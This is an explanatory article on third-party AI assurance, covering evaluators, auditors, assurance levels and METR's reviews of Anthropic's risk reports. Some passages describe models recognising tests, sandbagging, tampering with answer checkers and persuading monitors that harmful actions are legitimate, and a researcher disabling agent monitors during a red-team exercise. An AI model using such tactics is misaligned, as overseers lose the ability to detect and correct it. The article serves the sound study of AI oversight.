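# Third-party AI assurance: evaluators, auditors and standards bodies, and how they adapt to regulation

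## What third-party AI assurance is and who takes part

Third-party AI assurance is the work of outsiders who check whether an AI system, or the company behind it, is as safe and well run as its maker claims. They include non-profit laboratories that test models, accounting firms, certifiers, specialised start-ups and university researchers. They gather evidence, judge it and report a conclusion, so that people who cannot examine the system themselves can decide how far to trust it. The broader term "AI assurance" also covers the checks developers run on their own products.

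The idea of third-party assurance comes from accounting, where independent firms examine the financial statements that a company's managers prepare. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government advisory body, set out how to apply it to AI. It described two problems, which are finding out reliably whether a system deserves trust and explaining the finding to people who lack the expertise to check it. People trust a system that does not deserve it when the explanation claims more than the evidence supports, and they leave a sound system unused when good evidence is explained poorly. CDEI expected a market to do most of this work, driven mainly by businesses that wanted to know whether the AI they were buying would function.

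The United States put more emphasis on compulsion. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, asked the public how to hold AI makers to account, and received more than 1,400 comments. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) describes accountability as a chain in which information about a system feeds independent evaluations, which feed consequences such as legal liability. One of its eight recommendations was that federal agencies require independent evaluation of high-risk systems where needed. Alan Davidson, who ran NTIA, compared such audits to the financial audits of public companies, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024).

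The AI assurance market that CDEI anticipated did appear. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in British AI assurance, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third-party firms made up a fairly small part of this market, and the government described the quality of what was sold as "currently unclear".

### Why a developer's own word is not enough

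*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains why a buyer, regulator or insurer should not rely only on a developer's statements about its own model. Those statements are still worth reading, because the developer knows more about the model than anyone else does.

AI safety claims are hard to judge partly because much of the information needed to settle them is confidential. Sometimes there is good reason for this. If a company published exactly which biological-weapons scenarios it guards against, it would help people evade those safeguards. When companies do publish safety information, they often omit the test conditions or whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result. Most readers could not interpret the full record even if they had it.

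The other part is conflict of interest. The company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release is also trying to release before its competitors do. Safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Decisions can go wrong even when everyone is honest, because close-knit teams also talk themselves out of their doubts.

Together, these two facts harm the market. A careful developer pays for months of testing before saying its product is safe, but a careless one can make the same claim without spending anything. If buyers cannot tell the two apart, the careful company gets no reward for the cost of testing, a pattern economists call adverse selection. Insurers face a similar problem because they have little data with which to price the risk, and some exclude AI-related harm from their policies altogether. This may be changing. Investors now ask for assurance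 evidence before they invest, and insurers consider it in coverage decisions, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, published by the British technology trade association techUK.

Several people who signed *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that test or certify, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they have a stake in its conclusion. But CDEI reached much the same view in 2021, and there is some direct evidence for it. Brundage and colleagues note that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then fixed them.

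Outsiders have less motive than insiders to slant their findings, but they also know less and often cannot see enough to do the job well. British assurance firms told the UK government that poor access to information was a barrier to their work.

### First, second and third parties

Certifiers around the world use the vocabulary in *Conformity assessment* (2020), published jointly by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. It sorts assessments by who performs them. A developer that tests its own chatbot performs a first-party assessment. A hospital that tests the chatbot before buying it performs a second-party assessment, because it has an interest as a user. A third-party assessment is performed by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

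Whether an assessment counts as third-party depends on who controls it. An outside consultant who runs a developer's internal audit under the developer's direction is still doing first-party work, so a company's statement that it "brought in external experts" does not show that a third party was involved. Independence here means freedom from another organisation's control or authority. The definition does not mention payment, and most assessors are paid by the company they assess.

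Sources differ on whether government bodies count as third parties. ISO/IEC class regulators as second parties because they represent users' interests. Writers on AI use the term more loosely, and Brundage and colleagues count testing by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, as third-party assessment. In AI, "third party" now mostly means any assessor that is neither the system's maker nor its customer.

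### Five kinds of work

*Evaluation* means measuring what a model or system does, usually by testing it. A laboratory that sends a chatbot 1,000 dangerous requests and counts the refusals is evaluating it. *Verification* means confirming that a claim is true. For example, an outsider might check a developer's figure for the computing power used in training against the company's logs.

An *audit* is a systematic, evidence-based examination of whether claims are true or stated criteria are met. For example, a team might spend three months reading release decisions and interviewing staff to learn whether a company followed its own safety policy. Someone has to define the criteria before the audit starts. CDEI complained in 2021 that much of what was called AI auditing had no agreed standards and was closer to advice, which relies heavily on the adviser's judgement. Accountants use the word more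 narrowly. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the profession's international rules, ordinarily reserves "audit" for financial statements and treats it as one of several kinds of assurance (IAASB, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025).

*Certification* is a third party's formal statement that a product, process, organisation or person meets a standard. For example, a certifier might state that a company manages its AI in line with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. A company's statement about itself is called a "declaration". Certification gives a verdict, while an evaluation can simply report a number, but a certificate carries no legal guarantee of its own.

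*Accreditation* is formal recognition, by an authoritative body, that an assessor is competent and impartial. Accreditors, in CDEI's phrase, "check the checkers". Britain's accreditation body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which runs a programme for firms that want to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

### The chain of actors

These kinds of work link up into a chain. Each actor needs something from the one before it.

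| Actor | What it does | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmaker or customer | Decides that somebody must show a system to be safe in some respect | A requirement, often in general words |
| Standards body | Turns the general words into criteria and methods | A standard that assessors can apply |
| Accreditation body | Examines assessors for competence and impartiality | Formal recognition, for stated kinds of work |
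| Assessor | Tests the system or examines the company | A report, an opinion or a certificate |
| Assessed company | Opens its systems and records to the assessor, and fixes faults | The result, to customers, regulators and insurers |
| People who rely on the result | Buy, insure, permit or use the system, or refuse to | Money and permission, or complaints and legal claims |

The last row includes people who never chose the system, such as a job applicant whose form an AI screens. They need to understand enough about the system to exercise their rights, but they rarely see the assessor's report. Journalists and campaigners read some of these reports on their behalf. *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society together, counts independent researchers, as well as commercial firms, as assurance providers.

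Third-party assurance of the most capable AI models has gaps. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that standards for how developers should work with outside assessors were only beginning to form. Developers granted access through individual contracts whose terms were seldom public, and they could influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The assessor's authority therefore came largely from the company it was assessing. Assessors are also scarce. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), a chapter of the agency's report, explains that strict rules on independence and qualifications shrink the pool of assessors and may raise prices, but that loosening them lets in assessors whose conclusions are worth less.

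### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants have fixed terms for how thorough an assessment is. Their general standard for subjects other than past financial figures is International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000, which the Malaysian Institute of Accountants reprints in *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022). The definitions are based on "engagement risk", the risk that the assessor reaches the wrong conclusion about information that is materially misstated.

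For *reasonable assurance*, the assessor works until that risk is acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion that the statement is correct in all material respects. For *limited assurance*, the assessor does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the statement is wrong. The specimen wording in IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) is "nothing has come to our attention", followed by a warning that the assurance is "substantially lower" than in a reasonable-assurance engagement.

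Limited assurance must raise readers' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". This is a low minimum, and the assessor judges whether the work has reached it. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. An audit of a company's accounts gives reasonable assurance, and a lighter examination called a review gives limited assurance. According to IAASB, most countries that are making assurance of sustainability reports compulsory have started with limited assurance and plan to move to reasonable assurance. In AI, Brundage and colleagues start from the same distinction in their four proposed AI Assurance Levels. A press release that says "independently assured" could mean either kind, so the reader has to check the wording of the assessor's conclusion.

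### One claim, followed through

Suppose a company says on its website that its chatbot refuses requests for help with weapons. A university wants to license the chatbot for its students and asks for proof. In another case, a law might require it.

Nobody can test the sentence as it stands, because it does not specify whether "weapons" covers kitchen knives or a history essay on the atomic bomb, whether a half-answer with a warning counts as a refusal, or which of the chatbot's several versions and many languages it applies to. A standards body makes it testable by listing the kinds of weapon, describing how to draw up 1,000 test requests, setting a rule for scoring partial answers and allowing at most one harmful answer. CDEI separated measurement standards, which define how to count, from performance standards, which set how many is too many, and expected agreement on thresholds to come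 later and with more difficulty. People can accept the same scoring rule and still disagree about whether one harmful answer in a thousand is tolerable.

The accreditation body then examines a laboratory that wants to run the test, and its recognition covers only that test. It checks whether the staff can recognise a usable instruction for making a nerve agent, whether two testers give the same answer the same score, and whether the laboratory has ties to the company.

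The laboratory, as assessor, asks the company for the exact version that the students will use, its safety settings and the records of past failures. It can check test results that the company has already produced, which accountants call an attestation engagement, or do the measuring itself, which is a direct engagement. Suppose it sends 1,000 requests of its own and the chatbot refuses them all. If the requests are a random sample, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or some 3,000 harmful answers in a million such requests. That limit may not hold for people who badly want an answer, because they rephrase their requests and try again.

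With only this test done, the laboratory might offer limited assurance, meaning that it found nothing to suggest the claim is materially wrong. For a positive opinion it would want far more, perhaps weeks of determined attempts to break the safeguards, and evidence that the version it tested is the one the company runs. The word "refuses" also makes the claim apply both to last month's test and to next month's use by students. ISO/IEC use "verification" for claims about results already obtained and "validation" for claims about an intended future use, where an assessor can confirm only that the claim is plausible.

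The company sends the report to the university, which signs the contract, and to its insurer, which agrees to cover the product. Six weeks later the company connects the chatbot to a web-search tool, and a student gets a working answer to a question about explosives. The report was accurate about the version the laboratory tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change like this can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. In this invented case, nobody had arranged for that. The university complains to the company, the insurer reconsiders its terms, and the standards body learns that its 1,000 requests never covered a chatbot with web access.

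## How outside evaluators test AI models

Testing a frontier model requires expertise in how language models fail, a lot of computing power and the developer's permission to examine anything ordinary customers cannot see. Few organisations can do this testing rigorously and securely, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The Forum's members are leading AI developers, who decide which outside testers get access to their models.

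METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a Californian non-profit that measures how long and difficult a task a model can finish by itself. More recently it has also assessed how likely models are to act against their developers' wishes. Apollo Research, founded in London, specialises in testing models for deception, using situations in which a model could gain something by hiding what it is doing. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, writes software for searching large numbers of model transcripts and examining what goes on inside a model as it answers. SecureBio concentrates on the risk of biological weapons.

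The UK and US governments also test models, through the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers give these bodies access under voluntary agreements. In late 2024 the two jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Government testers can draw on classified knowledge about weapons. The Frontier Model Forum lists classified subjects among the areas where outside testing may help most, since developers may lack the data or expertise. Some US proposals would also have CAISI license private assessors.

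### From contract to publication

In September 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model. Such tests begin with a contract that sets the question, the confidentiality terms, who pays and who may publish. METR was not paid for this test and examined only whether AI was speeding up AI research. It asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was building the model. The result is not a general verdict on safety, because METR did not check whether Anthropic had complied with the thresholds in its own policies or whether the model was aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims its developer intends.

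Anthropic then gave METR access to the model for ten business days through an API, which lets software send requests to a model and receive answers. METR used five tasks. One was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another used a collection of rated arguments to test reasoning about concepts.

The right tests depend on the purpose of the engagement. An evaluator can check the developer's own tests (which the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation), examine the same safety claim with its own methods (robustness), or supply expertise that the developer lacks (supplementation). Re-running the developer's tests reveals ordinary mistakes, such as a biased scoring method or a result that changes when the prompt is slightly reworded. But a repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing, so someone also has to check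 whether, for example, a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology.

Running the tests takes a lot of judgement. A low score can mean that the model is weak, or that the evaluator gave it poor tools, a badly worded task or too little time. Evaluators therefore spend much of their access period trying to get the model to perform as well as it can. They then read the transcripts, because a model can pass a programming task by tampering with the program that checks its answer.

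The developer comments at the end of the process. METR drafted the Opus 5.5 summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The summary appeared in the system card, which Anthropic publishes alongside a new model. Brundage and colleagues want developers to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Readers of the Opus 5.5 summary cannot tell whether Anthropic made any changes or, if it did, whether they corrected errors or affected the conclusions.

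### What each kind of access can show

An evaluator with *black-box* access sends requests to a model and reads the answers, as a customer does. One harmful answer proves that the model can produce it, but many harmless answers prove much less, and they don't show why no harmful answer appeared. The model may lack the knowledge, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer.

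*Grey-box* access adds some of what lies behind the answers, such as a version of the model without safety training or filters, the reasoning the model writes before it answers, or records of how the developer trained it. A version without safeguards shows what the model can do. If experts spend weeks on it and still cannot get a working cyberattack, the developer's claim of low risk does not depend on filters that somebody might bypass. Written reasoning sometimes shows that a model had detected that it was being tested, although the reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer.

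*White-box* access extends to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and to its internal activity while it runs. An evaluator can retrain the model briefly to see whether dangerous abilities return, search systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards, and look for internal signals that accompany deception. Such access gives the best evidence of what a thief or a determined attacker could do with the model. Evaluators still cannot read the model's aims directly, because researchers cannot yet interpret most of those signals reliably.

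Some questions concern the company and cannot be answered through access to its model. To examine them, evaluators review documents and question the company, which comes close to auditing the company as a whole. METR based its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) on documents, written answers and interviews with staff. For a later review, of a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. SecureBio received more material when it examined Anthropic's account of chemical and biological risks. It was given the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered over 70 follow-up questions in two months, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

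In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR employees roughly the access that its own risk-assessment staff have, including company hardware, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) presents this as a way to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic withheld customer data, legally privileged material and its models' architecture, reasoning that METR also works with competitors and that architecture is easy to leak and seldom relevant to risk.

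Worries about leaks are reasonable, because an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an obvious target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and ran up a large bill on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

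### Testing without a contract

Many researchers have no agreement with the developer. They use the public product, under terms of service that often forbid attempts to defeat its safeguards, even though a safety test may require such attempts. The developer can close their accounts, and the researchers may also fear a lawsuit for breach of contract or a charge under computer-misuse law.

A *safe harbour* is a promise that people who test in good faith, and follow stated rules, will not suffer these consequences. A company can make the promise, or a legislature can write it into law. Brundage and colleagues want both developers and policymakers to provide targeted safe harbours, on condition that auditors follow established best practice. They also want to avoid a liability gap. Blanket immunity would protect a careless tester who published a working attack or exposed users' private conversations,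 and the people harmed might then have nobody to sue. A company's promise binds only that company and does not stop a prosecutor. Neither kind gives the researcher more access than a customer has.

### Who decides what the public reads

Evaluators have gained some control over publication. 春夏冬 describes the three tiers into which Anthropic now sorts them. In the lowest tier, Anthropic decides what to show evaluators, and they need its approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still make them remove information in categories fixed beforehand, but they may say publicly whether they thought the removal was justified. METR is in the top tier, which has about the same publication rights as the middle tier but deeper access. If Anthropic and an evaluator disagree about whether something falls into one of the removal categories, Anthropic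 decides.

The right to comment on redactions mattered in November 2026, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that the aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement on the central points, and METR reported that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

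### What a clean run of tests supports

The 0.3% limit on the invented chatbot's failure rate, after 1,000 refusals in a row, comes from a short calculation. Suppose the model fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

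If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/300, so the evaluator can say "under 1%". If the true rate were 1%, 300 trials would produce no failures only about one time in twenty. One failure in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials, so a claim of "under 0.1%" requires 3,000 trials without a failure, and a claim of less than one in a million requires three million.

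This assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose an evaluator writes 30 requests and rewords each of them ten times. If the model responds the same way to all ten versions of each request, the 300 trials provide only as much information as 30, and the bound is close to 10%.

It also assumes that the test requests are a random sample of real use, which is more often false. Suppose that one real request in a hundred uses a trick to get round the safeguards, and that the trick works half the time. The true failure rate is then 0.5%. An evaluator who left the trick out could run a million trials without a failure and report an upper bound of 0.0003%. That bound would be correct for requests without the trick, but more than a thousand times too low for real use.

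People who want a harmful answer also keep trying. If safeguards fail on 0.1% of attempts, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. For deliberate misuse, the failure rate per request matters less than the time and skill an attacker needs, so evaluators hire people to attack the safeguards as well as counting refusals.

### METR's October 2026 review

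Counting failures works badly for some of the worst risks, because nobody can run thousands of trials of an AI system sabotaging a company. Developers instead build an argument from several kinds of evidence, and outsiders check it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains such an argument about "misalignment in high-stakes settings", which covers models that might cause catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody gave them. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without detection. It considered severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If a model was misaligned only in particular circumstances, Anthropic expected its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent most of the harm.

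On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which describes the work as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They did not have the employee-like access announced five days earlier, because Anthropic had engaged them before then. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions.

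Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low on 15 July 2026, the date the report covers. Unlike Anthropic, they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a high risk if there had been one.

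Anthropic's benchmark for covert capabilities was a poor guide to whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring, because it left out tactics such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. 春夏冬 describes real incidents after the period covered by the report that involved such tactics. In some of them, a model behaved well in general but badly in particular circumstances that nobody had identified. Anthropic had argued that such cases were unlikely, and METR thought the incidents cast doubt on that whole argument.

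The non-public version of the report contained examples of past troubling behaviour and of how the monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR's reviewers judged that the monitoring was weaker than public information suggested, and that the risk of models sabotaging safety research was higher. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items and have people attack the monitoring system from end to end. They also wanted Anthropic to add to its list of dangers the possibility that models might corrupt the company's internal decisions about safety.

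METR's reason for agreeing weakens with each more capable model. If the models were safe chiefly because they were not capable enough, better safeguards would have to make up the difference. METR reached a similar position on another part of the August report, about AI that automates research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

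METR (2026) drew the same distinction between conclusion and evidence in an earlier review, of Anthropic's February report. It accepted that catastrophe from automated research was very unlikely but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. These reviews show that an evaluator will criticise a developer in print even when the developer holds a veto. They do not show what would happen if an evaluator rejected the developer's overall conclusion, because METR did not do so in any of the three.

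### Models that recognise tests

Test scenarios often contain signs that they are artificial, such as a company with an invented name, files that are too tidy, or an easy opportunity to misbehave. If a model notices these signs and behaves better, the evaluator learns little about how it acts outside tests. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". METR raised it as a concern in 2025, and Anthropic lists as a limitation of its August 2026 report that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

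Suppose a model recognises that it is being tested in four out of five trials and always behaves well in those. Then only 60 of 300 clean trials are informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate in real use rises from 1% to 5%. If it recognises every test, the trials provide no bound. In practice, nobody knows what proportion of tests a model recognises.

Evaluators can make tests harder for models to recognise by making them more realistic, for example by building them from records of real work, though each new generation of models may notice subtler signs. With white-box access, evaluators can look for the internal signals that accompany test recognition, suppress them, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They can also study models in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise, although any harm the models do there is real.

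Evaluators can also test what a model is able to do rather than how it chooses to behave. METR based its October conclusion mainly on this kind of reasoning. It is more robust, but a model that recognises a test might still underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Retraining the model on the task can often reveal a hidden ability, but an evaluator with only API access cannot do that.

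### Results that go out of date

The Opus 5.5 test lasted ten business days, and METR called it preliminary. The October review appeared three months after the date it described, and by then new incidents had weakened part of the argument under review. Such delays are hard to avoid when people have to read hundreds of pages and write about them carefully.

Brundage and colleagues propose dividing assessment according to how fast things change. Assessors would review slow-changing matters, such as governance, at intervals and after a serious incident or a new release. Software would continuously monitor the live product for changes in behavior. Another option is a team inside the company, like METR's at Anthropic, which can observe training and safeguards while they are running. This requires a lot of skilled people, however, and six of them cannot follow everything at a company that large.

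### Dependence on the developer's goodwill

All of these engagements were voluntary. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw.

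Gyges wrote in September 2026. A month later, Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's risk assessments, which answers part of the complaint. METR's reviews are also more critical than one would expect from a captured assessor. The point about authority still stands, however, because Anthropic describes its arrangement as voluntary. Anthropic compares it to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but the law gives those examiners access that a bank cannot withdraw. Fees might also bias an assessor's judgement, though the Opus 5.5 agreement involved none.

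Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information outside the excluded categories with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

### Attempts at common practice

The Frontier Model Forum describes its member companies' practices without prescribing any. Members differ in why and how they use outside assessors, and assessors differ in how they design their studies, so results are hard to compare. In the Forum's account, developers decide when outside assessment is useful and how deep it should go, so a developer can decide that a particular model needs none.

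The AI Evaluator Forum is an association of independent evaluators that includes METR and Transluce. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party assessments. It covers the terms on which evaluators work more than the tests they run. A shared minimum should make it harder for a developer to shop around for the most obliging evaluator, provided that evaluators insist on these conditions when a developer refuses them.

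METR has also put the same questions to several companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk that the companies might lose control of AI agents working inside them and covered the same month at all four. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

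In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues that people are discussing verification before the science can support it. Cotra writes that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Training may only have taught models to do well on the alignment tests. Cotra wants evaluators to investigate open questions as scientists do, and to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Competitors could then copy what works, scientists outside the industry could join the debate, and everyone could see which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly. METR tried to work this way when it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts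 AI models, in August 2026. It published an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code.

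## How auditors examine an AI company

Auditors test a company's models and check whether its account of its own conduct is true. To do this, they compare its claims with its records, interview its staff and examine its security. They examine the models that employees use internally as well as the public product, and they review how managers decide that a model is ready for release.

A METR researcher spent some weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the software that watches the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Standing in for a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR still thought that current models would find this very hard, because they plan in written reasoning that monitors can read. Monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost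 immediately. Sending requests to a model would not have revealed this weakness, because it was in the company's monitoring.

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise long before then, while the company is using the model internally. For example, a misaligned model might try to corrupt the training of its successor. Apollo believes tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident that METR investigated in August, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to station its own staff inside developers, so it would gain from the change it recommends.

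Auditors can't learn how a company works from documents alone. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, a Scientific American article of September 2026, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. A release checklist may have every box signed, but only the person who signed it can say whether anyone had time to read the test results.

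### Four errors that come from auditing a part

Miles Brundage and colleagues published the fullest plan for such audits in January 2026. Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, launched a non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), at the same time, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). AVERI exists to promote outside auditing. Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute plans some pilot audits but does not aim to become a regular auditor.

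The plan covers four kinds of harm: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. The list covered every entry that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. It leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

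Brundage and colleagues want auditors to focus on the company as a whole. An auditor can be right about one product and still give readers a false idea of the company's risks. They call this an *abstraction error* and describe four ways it can happen.

An auditor may examine only the most visible or best-behaved system, a problem called *portfolio blindness*. A frontier developer runs many systems, including research models, cheaper versions, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The flagship chatbot may be well controlled while an internal coding agent that no outsider has examined can change the company's own software.

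Even if the auditor picks the right system, its settings may change after the test, which is called *configuration drift*. The model itself can stay the same while engineers loosen a filter, rewrite the model's standing instructions, connect a new tool or send some users' requests to a different model. Connecting the web-search tool in the invented university's case was a change of this kind.

Components that are safe on their own can also combine into an unsafe system. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a single chat may still help someone who splits the task across several chats, or it may do harm as part of an agent that carries out a long series of steps. Conversely, a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk inside a system with strong controls. Good or bad test results for one component therefore don't settle how risky the whole system is.

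The fourth error is to judge a company's security by its product. A developer may protect its public service with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring but protect the model's weights much less. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without those safeguards. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen.

To avoid errors, auditors would examine the company's models and systems, computing hardware and governance together. Records of computing use can reveal a training run that nobody mentioned. Gaps in those records may mean that the company is hiding something or doesn't fully know how its hardware is being used. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and what the author stood to gain, helps an auditor decide how far to trust it.

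Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing the whole company from plausible cases, but nobody has measured how often narrow audits mislead people. METR came to a similar view through its own work and now thinks that assessing a company at regular intervals is much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing one model at release. However, with the same staff and time, auditors who cover the whole company examine each part less closely. Brundage and colleagues accept that some audits will concentrate on one area, provided the auditor relates the conclusions to the company as a whole.

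### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits vary widely in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose labelling each one with an AI Assurance Level (AAL). The level indicates how much the auditors checked for themselves and how much they took on trust. Each level includes the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness (estimated in January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
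| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, with filters on or off; written reasoning; written statements and some internal documents about the audited system | Private tests for dangerous abilities; brief attempts to break safeguards; document review; interviews with key staff | Achievable; early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff in safety, security, policy and product | Repeating some of the company's own tests; longer attacks on safeguards; checking for sandbagging; confirming that the audited model is the deployed one; comparing decisions with policy | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
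| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; any system, process or decision; internal messages about safety | Continuous monitoring of models and computing use; review of major decisions as managers make them | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 if investment begins soon |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Full access for several independently chosen teams; tamper-evident logs; short-notice visits to sites | Hardware checks; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers; attempts to fool the auditors' own methods | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 if investment begins soon |

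AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can find mistakes and carelessness but will probably miss deliberate fraud. At AAL-1 the auditor mostly accepts what the company says, and some other professions would not call work this limited an audit. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and might report that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular model.

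An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to work even if a company with large resources is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this standard from arms control, and they think the United States and China might one day need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

"Frontier AI Auditing", published in January 2026, recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. A leader might be a company that produced a system within the past year that was no more than three months behind the best at the time. The paper describes AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time of publication. The main obstacle is proving that auditors have seen everything relevant. For example, an employee can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and examining the company's other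 systems would not reveal it.

### Whether anyone has reached AAL-2

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. As of early December 2026, no published assessment appears to be labeled AAL-2, but several have some of its features.

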